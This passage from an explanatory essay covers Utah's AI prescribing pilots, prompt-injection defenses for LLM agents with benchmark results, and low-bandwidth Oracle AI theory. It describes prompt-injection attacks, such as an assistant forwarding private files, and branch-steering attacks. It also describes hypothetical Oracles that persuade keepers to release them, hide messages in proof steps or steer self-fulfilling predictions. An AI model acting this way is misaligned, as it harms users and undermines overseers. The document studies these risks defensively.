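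The permitted medicines include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin. The AI may not order any pills, including isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects. Fixed rules called *hard stops* require it to refuse patients or refer them to a doctor if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or if they have severe acne, organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the treatment.

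For most adults, the worst result of the wrong cream is irritated skin or acne that doesn't clear up. The risk of more serious harm often depends on facts the AI may not have. Doctors generally advise against tretinoin during pregnancy as a precaution, although little of it passes through the skin. A woman may use it for weeks before she knows she is pregnant. A patient may also have an undiscovered allergy.

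A misdiagnosis could be worse. If the AI mistakes a skin cancer for a pimple, the cream may do no direct damage, but the patient could lose months before seeing a dermatologist, and the harm would come from that delay, as with the missing bank card. Nolla passes patients who aren't improving to a clinician, so its weekly check-ins should shorten the delay, but only for patients who keep completing them.

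Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that dermatologists would have more time for melanoma if they saw fewer basic acne cases. He also hopes to accept patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. An AI that treated urinary tract infections would probably need to prescribe antibiotic pills, and a missed infection can spread to the kidneys, so mistakes could do more harm than they can with acne creams.

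### One reviewing doctor or two

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* binds Nolla to the safety protocol in the company's attached proposal. According to public accounts, doctors review every prescription at first and fewer later, but the accounts differ on the details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | The office's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One doctor approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent Utah doctors approve each prescription |
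| 2 | Daily review after the AI prescribes, for 500 patients | Weekly review after the AI prescribes |
| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

The FAQ describes a general model for pilots that start new treatments, so Nolla's own terms may differ. The press accounts are also unclear about where the second stage ends. KSL reports that it covers about the next 500 patients. The stage would then end at about the 600th patient, or at about the 500th if the 500 include the first 100.

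A second doctor would catch some of the bad prescriptions that the first missed. If each doctor missed one in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. The real improvement would be smaller because both would see the same photos and the same AI recommendation, so they would be likely to make some of the same mistakes.

According to the FAQ, advancing requires more than reaching a certain number of patients. Across "hundreds of cases", doctors must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed a single hard stop. A first stage of 100 patients could supply hundreds of cases only if many of them received more than one prescription.

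Companies in these pilots must also file monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, hard stops, referrals and complaints. They have 24 hours to report a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure, after which doctors must again approve every prescription. The office's director, Zach Boyd, gave a more limited description of the monthly reports, telling KSL that companies "just submit to us things like the number of patients that they've served" and any outcomes they observe.

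### What 100 or 500 good prescriptions would show

If Nolla's first patients all received suitable prescriptions, the rule of three, which also applied to Woebot's trial, would give the highest rate of harmful errors that is still plausible. The last column below shows the chance that reviewers would see no harmful errors if the true rate were 1 in 1,000.

| Patients without a harmful error | Highest plausible rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
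|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

The first stage can therefore catch an AI that often prescribes badly, but it would usually miss a rare danger. Even if the AI made no errors with 500 patients, its rate of harmful prescriptions could still be one in 167. These figures are also reliable only if reviewers recognize every error, and a doctor looking at the same photo might make the same mistake as the AI about a skin cancer.

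The record on hard stops may be based on even fewer people. If two of the first 100 patients say they are pregnant and the AI correctly refuses both, its perfect score comes from only two cases.

Later sampling is even less likely to find rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 prescriptions and 10 are harmful. Doctors who review a random 10% would, on average, see one of the harmful ones. The rest would be found only if patients or pharmacists reported them.

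Nolla also has evidence from beyond its first 100 patients. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, and Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If both figures describe the same cases, clinicians disagreed with up to about 400 recommendations. Many of these may have been reasonable differences of opinion, such as whether to start with azelaic acid or tretinoin. To judge the risk, a regulator would need to know how many involved a dangerous prescription.

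### The medical board's call to suspend Doctronic

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members wrote that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and decide whether the medicine still works. They warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the agreement only after the system was in use.

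The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answers the board's concern only for the first phase. In the third phase, doctors will see at most a tenth of renewals, and only after they are issued. The AI must perform well in the earlier phases before it reaches the third, but those phases are too small to rule out rare harms.

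The office makes a better argument in its May memorandum, where it compares the AI with ordinary practice. The board described how renewals should work, but many don't work that way. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

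The office acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Recent test results also matter most for long-term illnesses, which Doctronic's pilot covers. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or accept a free video visit, but let them decline both. It worried that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

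Supporters expect the pilots to help these patients most. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. But patients must start the request themselves, go online and photograph a label, which may exclude those with little access to technology (Drug Topics, 2026). The process also doesn't help patients who learn only at the pharmacy counter that their prescription has run out.

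State Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored the law behind the pilots. He said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the partnership ensures automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment", a description that fits the first phase better than the third.

### Results and legal responsibility

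Neither the May memorandum nor the FAQ gives an agreement rate or a count of harmful renewals for Doctronic's pilot. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI and the doctors agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases and on the most likely diagnosis in 81%. The study tested advice for new complaints, so it doesn't show how well the AI recognizes when someone should stop a long-term medicine. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the office.

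The office found a problem with Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. Nolla's agreement forbids such disclaimers from the start, and the FAQ requires companies to carry insurance that covers AI errors or to self-insure.

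Utah can waive only its own rules, not the FDA's. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Woebot Health closed its app because of the cost of that review. The office's FAQ states that the pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, but it doesn't explain whether Nolla's software needs the agency's permission.

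## Software agents limited to a fixed list of actions

An *agent* is a language model connected to software tools, so it can send emails, search files or issue refunds as well as write text. A typical agent takes a request, calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to decide what to do next. Developers can limit an agent to a fixed list of actions, much as Utah limited its prescribing AIs to a fixed list of medicines.

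One reason to limit an agent to a fixed list of actions is that an outsider may try to take control of it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a product review. The model receives this material as text, just like its user's request, and can't reliably distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's. An assistant asked to summarize an email might instead forward private files to the sender. Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, argues that designers should assume an attacker controls everything the model outputs after reading such text.

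### A chatbot with five actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit what a prompt injection can do. In the strictest, the *action-selector*, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model never reads the result.

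One of the paper's case studies is a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. Suppose it has five actions:

1. Show the customer's latest order.
2. Open a return form.
3. Show the store's hours.
4. Link to the password settings.
5. Connect the customer to an employee.

A customer types, "The table came with a cracked leg." The model outputs 2, the number of an action on its list, and the software opens a return form. If the customer then asks to see the order, the model can't follow instructions a seller has hidden in the order notes because it never sees the notes.

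Even an attacker who fully controlled the model could only make it choose among these five actions. This limit holds only if the software around the model rejects any output except a number from 1 to 5. The software must also identify the customer from the login rather than the model's output, or one customer might see another's order. Each action must be safe both on its own and as part of any series of these actions.

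Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the design "immune to prompt injections", which is true of instructions hidden in the results of actions. But the model still receives the customer's message, and people sometimes paste in text from a malicious website without noticing. Such text could make the model choose the wrong action, but it could not add an action to the list of five.

The model can also choose the wrong action even when no one is attacking it. A customer who wants to cancel tomorrow's delivery might get a return form, which does little harm because the customer can close it. If action 2 filed the return immediately, the same mistake would be more serious. The shop can reduce the worst-case harm by listing only actions that are easy to undo.

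Agents often seem to misuse permitted tools. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 500 simulated customer service conversations, each with set tools and a procedure to follow. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 90.6% of automatic checks that it had called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable one and finished the conversation. When five other language models judged whether it had handled the whole request properly, it passed only 45.0% on average. The judges often disagreed, with pass rates from 33.8% to 58.6%. Newer models would probably do better. These agents also wrote their own replies and read the tools' results, so some of their failures, such as claiming to have done something they had not, could not happen with an action-selector.

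### How a slot changes the guarantee

Five actions are too few for many businesses, so a developer may add a slot for the model to fill in. Each row below shows one change to the original list.

| Change | Possible outputs per message |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The return form takes one of four reasons | 8 |
| A new refund action takes a whole number of dollars from 1 to 199 | 204 |
| A new email action takes 50 tokens of free text | About 10²⁵⁹ |

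The refund action adds 199 outputs, but a reviewer can cover them all with one rule because they differ only in the amount. Free text is much harder to review. The software can still limit the agent to sending an email to a fixed address, but it can't guarantee what the email says. The agent could promise a refund the shop doesn't offer, include a link that leaks the customer's data, or write instructions aimed at the next AI that reads the email.

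Developers can avoid much of this risk with *typed slots*, which accept only certain kinds of value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model that reads untrusted material but can't act passes typed values to a second model that can. The second model receives only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which has room for a written command. The system also limits the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could encode text.

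In one shopping agent, a first model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how favorable it is and one for how relevant it is. A second model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. A dishonest review can still get a 10, but instructions in it can't make the agent buy something else.

*Trident* (2026), which describes a system built on a similar separation, measures how much untrusted material can affect an agent's plan. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among *k* options carries log₂ *k* bits. If the administrator allows *β* bits of answers and *σ* bits of signals about whether steps succeeded, an attacker can cause at most this many different sequences of visible steps:

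2^(*β* + *σ*)

For example, the planning model might request two facts about an email, whether it contains an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. The answers have 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations, so they carry 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits.

The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer, but the number of sequences it allows can be very large. In their harder test, a typical run used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of signals. Even the low end, 24 bits in total, would allow about 17 million sequences. The limit also doesn't measure how harmful the sequences are, and a single wrong yes could trigger a harmful action if the rules permit that action.

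### Limits on values and confirmation by the user

A value limit restricts what the agent can put in a slot. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* gives a sample rule that lets only users with a certain role issue refunds, and only below $200. Software outside the model checks each refund before it happens. As written, the rule doesn't limit the number of refunds, so ten refunds of $199 would all pass.

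Trident's example of paying a caterer uses stricter limits. The agent can make one payment of at most $5,000. The amount can come from the caterer's email, but the account number must come from the company's supplier records. An attacker who alters the email might make the company overpay a real supplier, but can't redirect the money to a new account.

As another safeguard, the agent can ask the user before it acts, as Erica does before sending money to Jorge. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions and that most people understand little of computer commands. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* similarly says that constant approval requests make users less vigilant and take away the independence that makes agents useful.

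Trident asked for approval about once per task in its harder test. Only 6% to 9% of these requests showed an action the attacker wanted, so a user would mostly see legitimate requests and might start approving them out of habit. If the user approved every request, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action.

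### Designs that let the agent do more

An action-selector can't handle a request such as "Find this month's invoices and email them to accounting", because it would have to read the files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' other designs let agents do more, but with weaker guarantees.

| Design | What the agent can do | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Choose a listed action | No unlisted action | The wrong listed action |
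| Plan-then-execute | Read results while following a fixed plan | No unplanned tool call | False or harmful details in a planned call |
| Map-reduce | Sort many documents, using a separate model for each | One document can't change how the agent judges another | A wrong judgment of that document |
| Dual LLM | Process untrusted text with a second model that has no tools | The planning model never reads the text | False or harmful text in the result |
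| Code-then-execute | Follow a program it wrote before reading the data | No step outside the program | Wrong data, or the wrong branch of the program |
| Context minimization | Write an answer after the system deletes the user's request | The request can't directly affect the wording | A wrong search, or instructions in the material it finds |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. With plan-then-execute, the assistant chooses two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it sees any calendar entries. An injection in an entry can't add a third step, but it can change the email's contents. In the invoice example, map-reduce would have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file could at worst be sent to accounting.

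A fixed plan offers less protection when it contains alternatives, such as "if the item is out of stock, order the substitute". An attacker who controls a web page the agent visits may be able to make it take the wrong alternative. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that 87.8% of such attacks succeeded against an agent protected mainly by its fixed plan. The researchers' defense also limits which sites and values each alternative can use. It blocked every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's normal task success. The same researchers designed the benchmark and the defense, so independent attackers might find weaknesses they missed.

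Guarantees can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that one protected agent can pass untrusted text to another, which treats it as a trusted request. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

### The cost in completed tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the tradeoffs of each design but don't measure them. Trident's researchers compared several systems on two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and ReplanInject, which the researchers created, contains 45 tasks that all require the agent to read untrusted material. CaMeL is a code-then-execute system, while FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and checks the labels before a tool runs. The comparison, published in November 2026, used GPT-4.1, an old model.

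| System | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| FIDES with user approval | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% |

The attack figures assume that the user approves every request. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. In 574 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs, its rules blocked a step for depending on untrusted data, even though the step contained nothing from an attacker. An action-selector would presumably complete almost none of the ReplanInject tasks, since it can't read the material they depend on.

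Only 20 of AgentDojo's tasks depend on what the agent reads while doing them, so results on that benchmark may understate how much a fixed list of actions limits assistants that handle email or documents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defenses, finds that most can't support tasks of this kind.

How much typed slots reduce task success also depends on the task. Jacob and colleagues' defense reduced successful attacks to zero in all three of their tests. Task success hardly changed for the shopping agent (21.8% without the defense and 22.4% with it) or for an agent that scheduled meetings (90% and 91%). For an agent that fixed software bugs, it fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Bug reports often contain explanations that don't fit into a typed slot as easily as a meeting time does.

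These restrictions may reduce task success less as models become more capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this pattern with their defense. Trident's researchers also examined 48 of its failures and found only one in which the agent needed text that the system kept from it. In most of the others, a model had made an ordinary mistake. Trident is expensive, however, because it calls three models. With GPT-4.1, an AgentDojo task cost about 12 cents, compared with about 1 cent for the unprotected agent.

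Better models may also need this protection less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defense. Adding CaMeL therefore stopped no additional attacks, and it reduced the model's success on ordinary tasks from 86.6% to 46.4%. But 12.9% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded against the unprotected model, and resisting known attacks doesn't guarantee that a model will resist new ones.

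### Restricted agents in commercial use

Companies can now buy some of these controls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) introduced rules in March that let customers control which tools an agent uses and what values it enters. In August, AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) introduced agents that can pay for online services, within limits that the customer sets and AWS's infrastructure enforces. Neither announcement reports how often the rules stopped a harmful action or blocked a useful one.

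These rules make an agent easier to audit, because a person can read them without understanding the model. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that this makes restrictions valuable even when a model or a person still makes some of the decisions. An auditor would also need to check that the rules are enforced, because a company could leave them in a test mode that records violations without blocking them. AWS offers such a mode for rules that customers write in plain English and software converts into code.

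Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES to its software for building agents, as an experimental feature. Developers must label each source of data, and the software treats unlabeled sources as trusted. Forgetting a label may therefore leave the agent open to attack, whereas forgetting to list an action in an action-selector only makes the agent less useful.

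## The low-bandwidth Oracle, a powerful AI limited to a list of answers

In AI safety theory, an *Oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. It has no tools or internet connection, so it affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers. Theorists worry that an Oracle might be far more intelligent than its users and have goals that conflict with theirs, whereas restrictions on software agents mostly guard against input that misleads the model.

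*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that an Oracle could do great harm just by answering questions. It could persuade its keepers to release it by promising an end to poverty or disease, or it could give them a brilliant invention with a hidden flaw. The paper cites an experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI. He talked three of five people into letting him out, although each would have earned $10 by refusing.

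An Oracle trained only to predict accurately might still manipulate people. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Oracle could improve its accuracy by making events easier to predict, or by getting users to ask easier questions.

One precaution in the earlier paper is to allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The Oracle would then need much longer to manipulate someone, but the risk would grow with every question.

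### A list, one question and a score

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed this precaution into a design called the *low-bandwidth Oracle*. They assume a worst case in which the Oracle is as intelligent as anything could be, at least one message it could write would get it released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an Oracle with open generation would always write such a message.

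The designers therefore give the Oracle a response set, *L*, that contains no such message. The best it can do is choose the highest-scoring answer on the list.

In the paper's example, *L* is a list of companies, and the question is which company's stock will do best over the next week. People read the answer, act on it if they like, and rank the companies at the end of the week. If the chosen company comes in at rank *r*, the Oracle's reward is

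(|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies. With five companies, the Oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

The reward depends only on the current question. If it also depended on later questions, the Oracle might give a poor answer this week so that next week's answer would lead people to release it.

### The most harm one answer can do

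A list of permitted answers limits the harm from any single answer, and the limit is easy to derive. Let *h*(*x*, *r*) be the harm of giving response *r* to input *x*. For each input, a selector *s* returns some response *s*(*x*) from the list. Whatever the selector does,

*h*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) ≤ *H*

where *H* is the highest value of *h*(*x*, *r*) over all possible inputs and all responses in *L*. This is true because *s*(*x*) is always on the list, so the pairing of *x* with *s*(*x*) is one of those that *H* already covers. The limit holds for a selector that is accurate, broken, under an attacker's control or superintelligent. Open generation has a limit too, but it is the harm of the worst text anyone could write.

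Reviewing each response by itself does not show what *H* is. Suppose a gas company's chatbot has three responses and receives three kinds of message. The table gives an invented harm score, from 0 to 100, for each pairing of message and response.

| Response | "My pilot light is out" | "I can smell gas" | "When is my bill due?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relight the pilot by following the steps on the boiler" | 0 | 100 | 1 |
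| "Leave the house and call the emergency line" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "You can find your bill in the app" | 2 | 60 | 0 |

A reviewer who reads each response with its intended question in mind sees only the three zeros on the diagonal. But *H* is 100, because the first response could cause an explosion if the chatbot sent it to someone who smelled gas. The review establishes only that *H* is at least zero, which was already known.

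A limit of 100 is true but useless, because the limit protects customers only when every response is tolerable for every input. Deleting the first response would lower it to 60, the harm of sending someone to look for a bill during a gas leak. The company could do better by starting every response with "If you smell gas, leave the house and call the emergency line." If this cut the harm of 100 to 10 and the harm of 60 to 5, *H* would be 10.

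Reviewers may not have to check every pairing to find *H*. They can ask, for each response, who would be hurt most by receiving it. For the imaginary pharmacy line, that means 200 difficult questions instead of 100,000 easy ones. The result depends on what the reviewers can imagine, though, and Tessa's writers did not foresee that their praise would reach a user who planned not to eat.

The reviewers also have to imagine facts about the user that the message leaves out. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who expects a coworker to try to upset her and asks what tactics to watch for. A list of tactics would help her, but it would also help a bully who sent the same message.

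Mattsson and colleagues prove a version of this problem for a broad class of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If public advice always lets a defender work out her best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can use it to work out his own. In another of their examples, two people each search one of two places for treasure and share it equally if they choose the same place. If an Oracle tells only one of them where to look, her average share rises from a half to three-quarters. If it tells both, each gets a half, which is what they would average without it. So a response that is tolerable for every message can still be intolerable for some of the people who might send one.

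### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that even if every answer in *L* is safe, pairs of answers in *L* × *L* may not be. For example, a pharmacy line might tell an adult, "You can take two paracetamol tablets now", and later, "You can take a sachet of this cold remedy now." Each answer is safe for someone who has taken nothing else. But many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so a customer who follows both answers could take a double dose.

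The single-answer limit still applies here if the input includes everything the customer has already been told. But the reviewers must then imagine each response at the end of every possible conversation, and the number of conversations grows very quickly.

A choice among *m* answers carries log₂ *m* bits, so a choice from a list of 32 carries 5 bits. Two rounds carry 10 bits, because there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs, and *t* rounds carry *t* × log₂ *m* bits.

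Suppose the 32 answers are the 26 letters, a space and five punctuation marks. No single letter can hurt anyone, but over 100 turns the system could spell out any 100-character message, including ones its designers meant to keep off the list.

Limiting the system to a list of sentences gives it less control over the wording, but the number of possible conversations still grows exponentially with the number of turns. Each choice among the pharmacy's 200 answers carries about 7.6 bits. Twenty turns carry 153 bits, enough for about 10⁴⁶ conversations. After about 113 turns, there are as many possible conversations as there are 50-token strings that a small language model could write, about 10²⁵⁹. A long scripted conversation can therefore contain as much unreviewed choice as a short generated reply.

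Most of these conversations would be harmless or make no sense, and an ordinary selector has no reason to look for the dangerous ones, but a superintelligent selector with a hidden goal might. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much is at stake in each choice. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle. One entrant suggested asking whether to release another AI that people believed was safe, and another participant warned against letting the Oracle "control you with a single bit."

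Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a question that has 1,024 possible answers, when the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits. The designers could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But if nobody can score the first half until the second arrives, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The designers can prevent this by scoring the first half and shutting that Oracle down before asking the second. This works only if people can check half an answer, and it would be impractical in a conversation about someone's health, where the results of advice may take weeks to appear.

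The solution also assumes that the Oracle's goal is limited to one question. When Armstrong announced the design in *Oracle paper*, a reader asked, "Aren't you just assuming that the AI will play nice?" He answered that the designers choose the Oracle's reward, so in theory they can train it with a reward that covers only one question.

However, training may not produce the goal the designers chose. A participant in the contest warned that developers mostly can't control whether an AI ends up pursuing the reward for one question or all its future rewards. If training fails, the limit *H* still holds for each answer because it doesn't depend on the selector's goals. But the Oracle might then plan a series of answers, and the protection against dangerous combinations would be gone.

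### Answers that make themselves come true

An Oracle that names a stock can make its price rise. Suppose that without any announcement, company A's stock would rise 4% in a week and company B's 3%. Being named adds one percentage point to A's rise, but five to B's because B is a small company. A would rise 5% and B 3% if the Oracle named A, while B would rise 8% and A 4% if it named B. Either answer earns the full reward, so the Oracle can choose which company does best.

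In response, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the Oracle stayed silent. They call these questions *top answer preserving*. The stock question would qualify if the Oracle's naming B added only half a percentage point to B's rise, because B would then rise 3.5%, still less than A. But the people asking have to know roughly how the public will react, which may be as hard to predict as the stock price.

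Their paper also describes a *counterfactual Oracle*. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the Oracle's answer from everyone and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. The Oracle is rewarded only on those occasions, so it gains nothing from influencing its readers. This design needs no list, but its answers predict what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong when people do. In a simulation with 26 invented companies, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 if the Oracle's forecast of 6 was published.

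Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that an Oracle is dangerous because it can choose between several answers that would all come true. He doesn't see influence itself as the problem, since people consult an Oracle to act on what they learn. In his example, a startup's founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the Oracle announces 0.1, the investors lose confidence and the probability becomes 0.1. Announcing 0.8 or 0.9 would also prove correct. An Oracle scored on accuracy could pick any of the three, and its choice might decide whether the company survives.

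Heitzig proposes that the Oracle report a set of probabilities calculated by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has nothing to choose. One version of the rule includes all three self-fulfilling values and gives the founder a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use. Another version starts from the 0.4 probability she would have had with no answer and reports values from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus a few isolated points above that, leaving out both hopeful predictions. This method tries to remove the AI's choice altogether, whereas the low-bandwidth Oracle limits how many answers the AI can choose from. It still depends on the AI honestly estimating how people would react to each possible answer.

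### Who writes the list and who checks the answer

The low-bandwidth design starts from a list of answers that are already safe, and making that list may take most of the effort. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length for a superintelligence, and a message as short as "Relight the pilot", which can be dangerous, would pass most limits.

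People could instead write the options themselves. One contest entry would have the Oracle recommend a course of action from a list "generated by humans" and reward it according to how well things turned out. This excludes any plan, dangerous or brilliant, that only a superintelligence could have devised. The Oracle can still steer people toward whichever option serves its goals. Another participant suggested that an Oracle might advise against stopping a hostile AI if that AI could later give it the maximum reward.

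Armstrong's example in the contest was a choice among a million AI safety projects. That choice would carry about 20 bits, four times as many as a choice among 32 answers, and no one could check beforehand that every project was safe to fund.

The example offers a way to score an answer when nobody knows which is best. People fund the team the Oracle picks and another team chosen at random, compare them after a year, and reward the Oracle if its choice did better. They don't have to know how the other 999,998 projects would have turned out.

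The comparison still depends on human judgment, so an Oracle could earn its reward by picking a project that only looks impressive. Another entrant wanted the Oracle to pick the passage in an AI safety plan that most deserved further study. Researchers would spend perhaps three months on the passage and rate their own progress. The entrant admitted that this rewards "apparent insight rather than actual insight", and the reply was that the problem would remain until someone could measure actual insight. Questions whose answers take decades to judge are even less suitable, because the Oracle must receive its reward before the next question.

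### What people would still use it for

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) reports that two entries shared the prize for the best low-bandwidth question. One question was where to find evidence of the most serious crime now being planned. Each permitted answer combines map coordinates with a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history, and investigators search the place the Oracle picks. In the other entry, people list possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI, and the Oracle picks one. They then spend equal time on that criticism and a random one, and the Oracle gets its reward if its choice proves more useful.

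Both questions suit the design because checking one possibility is much easier than searching through all of them. An Oracle could similarly point programmers to the line of code with the worst bug. The crime question also shows that an Oracle can be used harmfully even if its answer format is safe. Its author described the result as "a minimally intrusive police state", but people whose homes the police searched by mistake might find it very intrusive.

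The main objection is that a list excludes most of what people want from a very capable AI. Armstrong acknowledges that users could no longer ask whatever they liked or clarify a question through discussion. A list written in advance also could not have included some of the work AI systems have done. They recently proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time. An AI also helped port a program of about 500,000 lines to another programming language in under two weeks.

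Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest splitting a large question into small ones and checking each answer before moving on. In principle, an Oracle could build a proof by choosing each step from a list of allowed moves, with ordinary software checking every step. But a long proof would need thousands of choices, and many correct proofs contain steps that could have been different. Participants in the contest pointed out that an Oracle could use those steps to hide a message. Asking for the shortest proof would leave less room for a hidden message, but it may be very hard to show that no shorter proof exists.

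Companies would also have commercial reasons to avoid the design. Mattsson and colleagues note that competition discourages developers from deliberately making their systems less useful, though they think some loss of usefulness might be acceptable in favorable economic and political conditions. Genewein and colleagues expect that pressure to reduce human supervision will favor autonomous agents over systems that only answer questions.

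The strongest practical argument for the restriction may be that outsiders can check it. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* favors a rule that lets advanced AI do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen", because auditors would have some chance of verifying compliance. Agreeing on how much impact an autonomous agent should be allowed to have would be much harder. A list of 32 answers restricts an AI far more than a screen does, and an auditor could verify the restriction by confirming that ordinary software rejects any other output.

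In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to make the AI itself safe instead of confining one that may already have dangerous goals. They would train a predictor to explain a fixed collection of data and never reward it for what happens after people read its predictions. Separate software could withhold a prediction if releasing it seemed too likely to cause harm. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm in pursuit of a hidden goal.

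The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who deliberately misuse the predictor's answers. A low-bandwidth Oracle's limit covers both for a single answer, if the people who calculated *H* anticipated them.
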